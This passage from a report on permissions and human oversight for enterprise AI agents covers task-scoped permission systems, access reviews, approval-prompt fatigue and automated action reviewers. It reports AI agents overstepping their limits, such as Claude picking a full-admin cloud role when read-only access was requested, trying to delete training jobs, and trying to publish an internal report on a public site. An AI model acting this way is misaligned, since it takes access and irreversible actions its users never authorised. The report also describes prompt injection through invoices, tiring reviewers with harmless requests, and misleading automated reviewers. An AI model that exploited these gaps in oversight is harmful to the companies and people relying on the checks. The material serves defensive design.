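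With attributes, the system checks facts about the agent, the invoice and the request. A rule might allow a payment if the agent and the invoice belong to the same region, the amount is below 5,000 euros and the supplier's bank details have not changed in the past month. This rule replaces the ten regional roles. But it is only as reliable as the facts it uses, and an auditor can't look up a list of what the agent may pay, because the answer depends on each invoice.

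Relationship-based rules grant access according to connections between people, agents and data. An agent might be allowed to read invoices from any supplier whose account its team manages. If the account moves to another team, access moves with it and nobody has to edit a grant. But an employee who files an invoice under the wrong supplier changes who can read it, probably without realizing. Companies often combine the three methods, and Ibrahim and Li point out that a relationship-based system can represent roles as groups and attach many attribute rules to relationships as conditions.

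### From 30,000 decisions to 72

If the administrator spent two minutes on each of the 30,000 grants, she would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. By then, the average agent would have reached the end of its useful life. Giving all copies of a definition the same grants reduces the number of decisions to 1,200, which would take 40 hours. She can reduce it further by sorting the 200 definitions into eight templates, each covering 25 definitions and therefore 625 copies. Eight templates with six permissions each require 48 decisions. Somebody also has to assign each definition to a template, but that is a simpler choice.

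The figure of 48 depends on all 25 definitions on a template needing the same six permissions, which is unlikely. Suppose the invoice agent shares a template with an agent that registers new suppliers. Both need to read the inbox, read supplier records and email suppliers. The second agent also needs to create supplier records, change bank details and read tax documents. The template has to include everything either agent needs, so both get nine permissions, three more than each should have.

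If all eight templates grew like this, the administrator would make 72 decisions instead of 48, and the 5,000 agents would hold 45,000 permissions, 15,000 of them surplus. Some of the surplus would be harmless, but an agent on the shared template could change a supplier's bank details and then pay the new account. Companies have long divided these two duties between employees to prevent fraud. A mistake in a template also affects 625 agents at once. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns that a misconfigured permission may do more harm with an agent than with a traditional service account, because agents can work across several systems in one workflow.

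The administrator can vary the level of detail by task. She could keep broad templates for reading the product catalog and write narrow ones for anything that moves money.

### Permissions for a single task

Even a role template that fits the invoice agent perfectly lets it read every supplier's record when it is paying only one. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* therefore proposes treating the role as an upper limit. For each task, a classifier selects only the permissions the agent needs from that role, and company policy rules out dangerous combinations. An attacker who manipulates the agent then can't misuse credentials it never received.

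*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several ways to narrow a task's permissions: limiting which tools an agent can see, allowing a tool only when the current step needs it, restricting the values the agent may put into a call, limiting how much data comes back and limiting what a sub-agent receives. For the invoice agent, the values matter most, because permission to schedule a payment is dangerous if it doesn't specify the recipient. Yet the audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it examined limit which tools a model can see but by default don't authorize each call.

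Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a system, *Progent*, that sets permissions separately for each agent. Suppose an accountant tells the invoice agent to pay invoice 7731 if it matches the purchase order. Progent would handle the task roughly as follows.

1. A language model reads the accountant's request and drafts a policy, a list of the tool calls the agent may make and the values they may contain. At first the policy allows the agent only to open invoice 7731.
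2. The agent opens the invoice, which shows the supplier and the order number. The model proposes adding permission to read that order and pay that supplier. A solver, a program that compares the two policies mathematically, finds that the new one allows calls the old one did not, so the change needs approval.
3. The agent reads the order, which is for 1,840 euros, and the model proposes limiting the payment to that amount. The solver finds that the old policy already allowed every call in the new one, and Progent applies the change without asking.
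4. Before each tool call runs, a separate program compares it with the current policy and blocks it if no rule allows it.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account, both the agent and the model that drafts the policy may follow it. The agent still can't make the payment, because adding the account would expand the policy, which requires approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks in which the tools return text containing malicious instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB (Agent Security Bench) covers ten other scenarios. In most of the tests, the agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-4o, which also wrote the policies.

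| Benchmark | Model running the agent | Successful attacks without Progent | Successful attacks with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | gpt-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | gpt-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Progent stopped more than 90% of the otherwise successful attacks in every row, even though Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the policies, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

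Shi and colleagues report that gpt-4o completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, and that the success rate with other models either held or fell slightly. The success rate was lower when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task than when it could expand.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist more attacks on their own, leaving less for Progent to stop. The remaining 1% still matters for a large fleet. If real attacks succeeded as often as those in AgentDojo, someone who emailed the company 100 malicious invoices could expect about one to work.

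*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which examines an earlier version of Progent, objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies and that malicious tool results might loosen the rules. The solver now prevents the rules from being loosened silently, but a person can still approve a bad change. The paper also notes that Progent controls only tool calls. An attacker could still make the agent tell the accountant that a forged invoice is genuine, and she might pay it herself.

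Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, rely less on a language model. Many services already divide their functions into OAuth scopes, such as permission to read calendar events. MiniScope takes the agent's plan, a list of the calls it intends to make, and looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them, where a scope costs more the more functions it allows. If x_v is 1 when MiniScope selects scope v and 0 when it doesn't, the problem is to

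minimize Σ cost(v) · x_v

while selecting at least one suitable scope for every call in the plan. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always give the smallest total, since a broader scope may cover several calls at once. MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't yet have, then blocks calls outside the approved scopes.

Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and compared MiniScope's choices with those of language models. GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest grant in 70 to 83% of cases, while the open models Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B found it in 20 to 34%. On tasks that involved several applications, GPT 5's grants allowed 12% more functions than necessary and Claude Sonnet 4.5's allowed 47% more. MiniScope added 1 to 6% to the running time. Asking GPT 5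 instead cost about six cents per request on the most complex tasks, which would be $6,300 a day for the company's 100,000 sessions. Current models may choose better and cost less.

The tests measured the size of the grants, the delay and the effort for users, but not how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks agents fail to complete because of it, so its benefits are harder to compare with Progent's. Zhu and colleagues also examined the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude reach other applications, and found that six requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only features for reading email, but its permissions also allowed changing and deleting it.

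It isn't always clear which grant is the smallest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether MiniScope's solution is the only optimal one. For example, if an agent has to read one calendar, one sufficient grant might let it read every calendar, and another might let it edit only that one. MiniScope chooses between them by counting the functions each grant allows, so listing a folder counts as much as deleting it unless a developer supplies different weights.

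The plan itself may also require too much. To find duplicate bills, the invoice agent could compare invoices inside the company's database, or it could upload them all to an outside analysis service. MiniScope would calculate the smallest grant for the upload without asking whether the agent needed to upload anything. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should begin with the choice of plan. If Π is the set of plans that would do the job well enough, A(π) is the access that plan π requires and G is the access the agent already has, the agent should look for

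a plan π in Π such that A(π) ⊆ G

and request more access only if it finds none. Models don't reliably make this choice on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

A task permission can also outlast the step that needed it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorizing each request correctly and maintaining least privilege for the whole life of a grant. Even if every check is correct, an invoice agent that reads a malicious email in its ninth step may still have access it needed only in its second.

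### From a user to an agent to a sub-agent

Suppose the accountant asks the invoice agent to pay everything the company owes one supplier, and the agent starts a sub-agent to look for discounts in the supplier's contract. OAuth's token exchange procedure covers this case. As in Microsoft's system, the agent's software trades the accountant's token for one that identifies both her and the agent. The software can then exchange that token for one that also lists the sub-agent as the current actor and the invoice agent as the previous one. The contract archive can then log the accountant and both agents.

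Recording the names doesn't limit what the sub-agent may do. For authority to shrink at each step, the sub-agent's permissions must be the overlap of three sets:

R(sub-agent) = R(accountant) ∩ R(invoice agent) ∩ R(subtask)

where R is the set of permitted actions. The accountant may read contracts, sign them and schedule payments. The invoice agent may read contracts and schedule payments. The subtask requires only reading this supplier's contract, so that is all the sub-agent may do. The authorization server has to apply this rule, because token exchange does not by itself guarantee that each new token is narrower. South warns that chains of agents lack clear mechanisms for narrowing.

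Some designs build the narrowing into the credential. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, which uses tokens called Macaroons. Anyone holding a Macaroon can add restrictions to it, but nobody can remove them. The invoice agent's software could add "read only" and "this supplier only" before passing the token to the sub-agent. However, the restrictions may still be too loose if a language model chooses them.

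Another approach is to fix the maximum permissions before an attacker can influence them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets this maximum for the whole task before the agents have read the project's files or any tool output. An agent that starts a sub-agent proposes permissions for it, which must stay within that maximum.

Software can also lose restrictions when it converts a policy into a token. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, but the token records only that the agent may send mail. The mail service can verify the token correctly and still deliver a different document to Bob.

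### The Agent Controller Engine

Ibrahim and Li propose keeping delegations in the permission system itself, where the system can look them up at each request, instead of relying on limits written into a token. Their design, the Agent Controller Engine (ACE), adds agents to the rules that a company already has for its staff. An agent may open a folder only if it meets two conditions. A chain of valid delegations must lead to it from a person who may open the folder herself, and it must have an active session in a scope, such as a department or project, that includes the folder. In symbols, the agents that may open folder o are

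Allowed(o) = Delegated(o) ∩ InScope(o).

Suppose the accountant can view the payables folder and delegates that access to the invoice agent until six o'clock. The company starts a session for the agent in the finance scope, which includes the folder, and the agent can read the invoices. The delegation expires at six, and the agent's next access check fails without anyone having to delete a grant. If the accountant changes jobs at noon and loses her access, the agent loses it too, unless another person with access has also delegated to it. Delegations can have other conditions, such as a region or a limit on how many times agents may pass them on.

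Ibrahim and Li prove that, for permission systems that meet certain requirements, every access by an agent has an authorized person, a valid chain and a suitable session behind it. They also prove that adding agents doesn't change what employees can open. They don't prove that authority shrinks at every link in the chain, because they leave a general theory of narrowing to future work. ACE can't stop a request that never passes through it.

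Ibrahim and Li timed permission checks with and without agents, using artificial permission data modeled on Google Drive and Slack, in 13 sizes. In the largest Drive test, which had 1,000 users and 500 agents, adding the agents made the median check 30% slower but more than doubled the average, so a minority of checks must have become much slower. The median time to record a new delegation and session was between 4.5 and 9.4 milliseconds. If the company made such an entry for each of its 100,000 sessions and 300,000 sub-agents a day, it would make about five entries a second on average, which would keep the laptop busy less than 5% of the time. The test had only a tenth as many agents as the company, and real permission data may be messier.

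### Agents with several users

ACE requires only one authorized person, which is too weak when an agent answers several people at once. Suppose the invoice agent works in the finance team's chat channel. The finance director is allowed to see lawyers' bills for a secret takeover, but a trainee in the channel is not. The trainee asks for the month's largest bills. Because the director has delegated her access to the agent, the check succeeds, and the agent posts the takeover bills for everyone in the channel to read.

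To avoid this, the agent should use only the data that every member of the channel may see:

R(shared agent) = R(user 1) ∩ R(user 2) ∩ … ∩ R(user n).

This overlap can be small. If ten people can each open 90% of the invoices, and the 10% closed to each person is independent of what is closed to the others, the agent may use only about 35% of them. The company could instead have the agent reply to each person privately, using that person's rights, but it would then have to keep the conversations separate so that information the agent found for the director didn't appear in an answer to the trainee. According to South, no popular protocol supports agents that several users share.

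### When every step is allowed

All these checks can approve each request correctly and still allow a harmful sequence. The invoice agent needs to read suppliers' bank details and to email suppliers. If it reads one supplier's details and emails them to another, both actions are within its permissions. If payments above 5,000 euros need approval, it could pay a fraudulent bill for 24,000 euros without approval by making five payments of 4,800.

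Dividing duties between agents helps less than dividing them between people. If one agent may change bank details and another may pay invoices, neither can divert a payment alone, but an attacker who can email both might manipulate each in turn. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining, before deployment, how permissions spread across several agents could combine. Templates make this more practical because they leave fewer combinations to check. The 72 permissions in the company's eight templates form 2,556 pairs, which a person could review in about 85 hours at two minutes each, whereas 30,000 individual grants form about 450 million pairs. Reviewing pairs would still miss harmful sequences that need three or more steps, and the 72 permissions form 59,640 sets of three.

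A company can forbid some pairs of permissions outright, as Noyan suggests, but the invoice agent's job requires it to both read bank details and send email. Its rule therefore has to depend on what the agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that keep such a history, including Bounded Agents, which records each session's actions and budget and rejects prohibited combinations. One rule could allow the invoice agent, once it has read a supplier's bank details, to email only that supplier for the rest of the session. Another could limit the total it pays one supplier in a day, which would stop the five smaller payments.

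Rules based on history require the company to keep an accurate shared record. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent that may buy one item gives two sub-agents permission to buy one item each. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the system must check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in a single step, so that the sub-agents can't both claim the last item. If a purchase then times out, the system has to keep the allowance reserved until it finds out whether the purchase went through, even if that delays legitimate work. A conventional program would repeat the same request, which the shop could recognize as a duplicate, but an agent might split the order or try another tool, making the duplicate harder to recognize.

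The company also has to decide how much history the rules should cover. If they cover only one session, an attacker can spread the steps over two. If they cover all 25 copies of the invoice agent, a mistake by one copy can block the others. The rules can't take account of actions the monitoring software doesn't record.

Information-flow rules apply to data rather than actions. The company labels each piece of data with who may receive it and how far to trust it, and software keeps the labels attached as the agent works. A supplier's bank details might be labeled "this supplier only", and that label would also apply to any message containing them, even one the agent wrote many steps later. Labels also help against prompt injection, because a rule can prevent untrusted text in an invoice from determining who receives a payment. Zhou and Zhang describe two such systems. CaMeL separates planning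 from data handling and tracks which values each result depends on, while Fides tracks confidentiality and trustworthiness labels throughout the agent's work.

Shi and colleagues, who present Progent as easier to add to existing agents, say that CaMeL requires changes to an agent's internal design and affects its success at tasks, and that Fides requires someone to label the data sources in advance. Labels can also become too restrictive as an agent combines data. A monthly report based on 40 suppliers' invoices inherits the restrictions of all 40, so almost nobody is allowed to read it until someone with authority approves its release. The company needs exceptions for such cases, and each is another permission someone must decide on. There is no agreed way to compare these drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that tests measure wrongly refused requests,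 delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents.

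## Can every agent and every request be reviewed one by one?

Rules can settle most requests automatically, but somebody still has to decide the exceptions and check that the rules are right. A company can review an agent's purpose and the access it asks for before the agent starts work. It can hold periodic access reviews, in which a responsible person confirms that each grant is still needed. Or it can have a person approve an agent's actions one at a time, before they take effect.

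The example company can realistically review agents before launch if it reviews definitions instead of copies. It creates about 10,000 agents a year, with 25 copies of each definition, so its developers write about 400 definitions. Reviewing them at ten hours each takes 4,000 hours a year, or two to three full-time jobs.

A quarterly access review takes more time. At five minutes each, 30,000 grants take 2,500 hours a quarter, or 10,000 hours a year. That is the work of about six full-time employees, if each works about 1,700 hours a year. The company would more likely divide the work among the managers who sponsor the agents. With 100 managers and 50 agents each, every manager would need 25 hours a quarter to check 300 grants.

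People cannot feasibly approve every action. Reviewing a million actions a day at 30 seconds each would take 8,333 hours, which is more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts. Allowing for days off, the company would need almost 1,800 reviewers, more than one for every three agents.

### Access reviews that remove very little

Rules on financial reporting, banking and health data require many organizations to conduct access reviews. The software vendor Zluri surveyed 215 decision-makers at US companies that conduct these reviews and found that 47% do so quarterly and 27% monthly.

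Ten specialists surveyed for *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) estimated that, on average, 22.8% of the access in medium-sized and large organizations is excessive. Baumer and colleagues contrast this with a case study in *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021), in which reviewers at a real organization revoked only 1.2% of the grants they checked.

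At those rates, the illustrative company would have 6,840 surplus grants, and a quarterly review would remove 360, taking about seven hours for each one removed. The two percentages come from different organizations and the first is an estimate, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, removing 1.2% of grants would be enough only in an organization with unusually few surplus grants.

For *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed people who carry out access reviews. The interviewees described the reviews' scale, technical complexity and frequency, as well as human error. Reviewers are also likely to get complaints only when they revoke access by mistake, the same imbalance that keeps old service accounts alive. Requiring more work for each approval may not change this. A specialist told Baumer and colleagues about a company that required a note for each reviewed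 grant, where one user typed question marks into every field.

Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 102 university students played the manager of a marketing department and reviewed 160 grants. Half the grants were excessive, and a one-page description of the department gave enough information to judge every grant correctly. The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds a grant. Of the grants they kept, 21.6% were excessive. Based on these averages, they missed roughly a quarter of the excessive grants and revoked about one in eight of the legitimate ones.

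The researchers hoped that preselecting an answer would help. When the software preselected "accept", students finished in 19 minutes instead of 26 and made about as many mistakes. When it preselected "reject", they revoked more grants overall, including more legitimate ones, but left more of the excessive access in place. Some of the researchers work for Nexis, which makes the review software used in the study. The students also had an answer sheet, which made their job easier than that of most managers, who review access without one.

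A manager who reviews an employee's access knows roughly what the employee does, but she may know almost nothing about an agent she inherited from a colleague. The company could get better decisions by asking reviewers to make fewer of them. Its eight templates contain 72 permissions, so spending an hour on each would take 72 hours a quarter. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 200 definitions to check that it still belongs on its template would take another 50 hours. The total is about a twentieth of the 2,500 hours, and reviewers would have time to find out what a permission does.

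A quarterly schedule can also leave a change unreviewed for three months. IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, lists event-driven reviews alongside those led by managers and system owners. If adding a payment tool to an agent triggered a review, someone would look at the new permission while the developer still remembered why she added the tool.

### How people answer permission prompts

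The best evidence on approving single actions comes from coding agents, which run commands on a developer's computer. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

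Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether users would refuse a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 30 seconds a prompt, the illustrative company's reviewers would reach their fiftieth prompt after 25 minutes, with most of their shift left.

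Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, but they knew someone was evaluating them. Even if developers at work refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

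Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust, which matters if a company uses that record to decide which actions no longer need approval.

Many users remove the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written standing rules for shell commands, and many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did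 not explain what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the file contains.

More prompts can therefore make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks a reviewer for approval five times with one that asks hundreds of times, with a malicious action hidden among the routine ones. The second reviewer sees more actions but may be less likely to catch the malicious one. This argument rests on a model of fatigue, not a study of people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers fits it. An attacker could exploit this decline by making an agent send dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking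 summaries.

People seem to pay more attention when a prompt asks for a decision they care about. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Plans explain what the agent intends to do, and there are far fewer of them than individual requests. At the illustrative company, a clerk could approve "refund this customer 80 euros and close the complaint" instead of ten separate requests. Even so, reviewing 100,000 plans a day at 30 seconds each would take 104 people working full time, so the company would have to require a person's approval only for plans that could do serious harm.

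*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving reviewers between tasks, auditing their decisions afterward, and separating reviewers from people who benefit from an approval. These are sensible precautions, especially the last, because a clerk with a queue to clear has a reason to approve every refund.

### Half a million apps and agents at Microsoft

Microsoft has had to decide which agents its staff should review. Around the time it announced its registry, Agent 365, it counted more than 100,000 agents in its own organization. By April 2026, it had more than 500,000 enabled apps and agents, according to Powers, Jangir and Johnson (2026) in *How Microsoft Does IT*. This total includes conventional apps, and they don't say how many of the items are agents. Reviewing each item for ten minutes a year would take 83,000 hours, or the work of about 49 full-time staff.

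Microsoft could not examine every agent in depth, even with specialists outside its team of AI administrators carrying out the detailed security and privacy reviews. The team began as five people who did the work part-time and met once a week. It now includes two full-time AI administrators and has brought in administrators for identity, data protection and threat detection.

It sorts agents into four risk bands before publication:

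- Green agents receive automatic approval.
- Yellow agents can go into use while reviewers are still examining them.
- Amber agents have to wait until reviewers approve them.
- Red agents need a special exception.

The band depends on what data an agent can reach, whose permissions it uses, whether it can change anything, how independently it acts and whether security staff could detect and block it. According to Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, for example, an agent that only retrieves information from a SharePoint site, where teams store shared documents, needs no review, but a custom agent in the company-wide catalog must pass security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI reviews.

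Automatic approval is reasonable for a read-only agent if Microsoft has set the permissions on its documents correctly, because the agent's access is tied to its creator's. But if someone has accidentally opened a salary file to all employees, an agent makes the file much easier to find. Agents in the yellow band carry a different risk, because they may do damage before a reviewer reaches them.

Microsoft's general policy requires every agent to have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee, so that someone is still responsible for the agent if one owner leaves. It also requires administrators to delete agents that lose their owners or break the rules. The details depend on how an employee built the agent, as these examples from Powers and colleagues show.

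| Agent | Does Microsoft enforce ownership? | What limits its life |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent from Agent Builder, with no files or actions | No | Deletion if it has no owner |
| Agent Builder agent with embedded content | Yes, with a second owner named when the agent is shared | Deletion if it has no owner |
| SharePoint agent | Yes | The site must follow policy and its owner must confirm it is still needed |
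| Copilot Studio agent in a personal workspace | Yes | Deletion of the workspace when the owner leaves |
| Copilot Studio agent in a custom workspace | Yes | The workspace must follow policy and its owner must confirm it is still needed |

Microsoft therefore doesn't enforce its two-owner rule on the simplest agents, for which it considers a change of owner low-risk. Agents that professional developers build follow the rules for registered applications, and Microsoft expects new ones to comply within 14 days.

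Attaching the rules to a site or workspace saves a lot of work. If a workspace contains 40 agents, its owner confirms one workspace instead of 40 agents. But she may confirm it because she needs only three of them, and the other 37 are then kept too.

Much of the system is incomplete. In April, Powers and colleagues described "partial blind spots" in monitoring and marked some of the automated lifecycle rules as still to be determined. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* reported in August that Microsoft considered its operating model unfinished, with lifecycle support, risk signals and automation still changing. One product manager had expected the technology to be the hardest part, but found it harder to get IT, security and business teams to routinely make decisions each week from the same facts.

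Microsoft sells Agent 365 for $15 per user per month, so it has a commercial interest in presenting its own use as a model. Its accounts show that a small team can administer such a system, but not how accurately the system sorts agents. Microsoft doesn't report how many agents in the green band should have been in a higher one, or how many deletions removed an agent that somebody needed.

### Code changes at Meta

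Meta has published outcomes for a similar system, which reviews code changes rather than agents. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year and that agents accounted for over 80% of the growth. The changes also became longer, and human reviewers fell behind.

Meta built a system called RADAR to approve the safer changes automatically. It handles a typical change written by an AI agent as follows.

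1. RADAR checks where the change came from. Each standard set of instructions for Meta's coding agent must have 60 days without causing a production incident, and few of its changes may have been reversed or rejected. Meta also caps how many changes each set may make in a day.
2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code that affects financial reporting.
3. A statistical model estimates the risk of an incident. Instructions with a good record can use automatic approval for the safest 50% of changes, and others only for the safest 20%.
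4. A language model reads the code. It must find no sign of risk and give its judgment a confidence of at least eight out of ten.
5. An approved change takes effect after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. If it fails any check, it goes to a human reviewer.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 into use. Engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Meta's experts examined the incidents and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

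The comparison favors RADAR because RADAR handles changes selected for their low risk. For example, Meta's risk model can flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, even before review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal estimate. A fairer test would send a random sample of low-risk changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

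The example company could borrow the requirement for a clean record. A new invoice agent might need approval for every payment during its first 60 days, and after that only for large ones. However, a company may never recover a payment to a criminal, while Meta can usually reverse a bad code change. The 60 days should start again when a developer changes the agent's model or instructions, because the earlier record becomes less informative.

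### A second model that reviews each action

A company that can't employ 1,000 people to check actions can use a language model instead. Before an action runs, the model approves it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. The model checks whether the action fits what the user asked for, whereas the fixed policies in Progent compare a call with a list of allowed values.

Claude Code's "auto mode" allows actions such as reading files and editing the current project without review. For most other actions, a classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that leans toward blocking. If that answer is to block, the classifier reviews the action again with more reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. This prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action and keeps instructions hidden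 in documents from reaching it. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI uses a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands, and asks before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this works inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. A separate agent reviews the other 720 and approves 713. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of the seven denied actions and stops to ask the user about the other three.

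With the same proportions, the illustrative company's agents would make 72,000 requests a day that need review. Spending 30 seconds on each would take 600 hours, or a full shift for 75 people. With automated review, only 300 requests a day would reach a person. Reviewers could spend five minutes on each, which is enough time to read the case, and the work would take 25 hours, or a full shift for about three people.

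The savings depend on how often the reviewing model is wrong. The table gives published results, with OpenAI's figures converted from success rates to error rates.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
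| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | |
| Trębacz and colleagues: artificial cases of agents exceeding a request | 9.7% | |
| Trębacz and colleagues: artificial prompt injections, three attack types | 0.7% | |
| Trębacz and colleagues: real requests that users had approved | | 0.9% |

The 17% represents only about nine misses out of 52 in the most realistic test of harmful actions. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. The same question could arise if a clerk told the refund agent to "sort out" a complaint and it decided to refund a whole year's orders.

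Ambiguous instructions can make the results much worse. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a test of an early version on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, such as deleting old files or cancelling a job. Auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the risky actions it did review. Another language model did most of the grading, with human checks. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the systems it protects, and says the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

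If one in 10,000 of the illustrative company's actions were harmful, there would be 100 harmful actions a day. If the reviewing model missed 17% of them, 17 would take effect every day. The model would also block about 4,000 harmless actions. Anthropic limits the disruption from these mistakes by returning the refusal to the agent with an explanation, so that it can try another approach instead of waiting for a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that an agent looking for another approach may find one that also exceeds its task.

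Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped on the company's own systems. In the first, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In the second, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 computing units and to delete others that were running training jobs. In the third, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public site instead. The oversized role in the first case would have been particularly hard to find among thousands of grants in an access review three months later.

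Trębacz (2025) said in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a model reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. That figure doesn't measure how many faults the model misses. The same underlying model also writes code, so the author and the reviewer may overlook the same mistake. Using a reviewing model from another supplier could reduce this risk, although two models trained on similar material may still share some weaknesses.

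Both companies acknowledge that automated review has limits. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. It also can't stop a harmful action inside the sandbox, because it doesn't review actions there. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The illustrative company would likewise keep human approval for large payments and changes to suppliers' bank details, even if the model approves them.

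### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruiting staff, assessing creditworthiness or deciding school admissions, as well as safety components of some regulated products. The refund and invoice agents probably fall outside these categories. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall within them, even if the company classed it as low-risk because it can only read files.

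Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Oversight should match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

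Article 14 also requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A recruiter who confirms 500 rankings at eight seconds each has the authority to override them but little time to work out when she should. To satisfy the article, a company would probably do better to give her fewer cases, the reasons behind each ranking and enough time to disagree.

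The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, move the date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

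## How much must be logged, and can the log show who did what?

Nobody watches most of the million actions that the illustrative company's agents take each day. When one turns out to be wrong, the company depends on its audit log to find out what happened. A typical log line, such as "refund-agent-0417 read customer record 20931, allowed", shows that the access took place, but not who wanted the record or why the agent chose it.

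### Tracing a wrong payment

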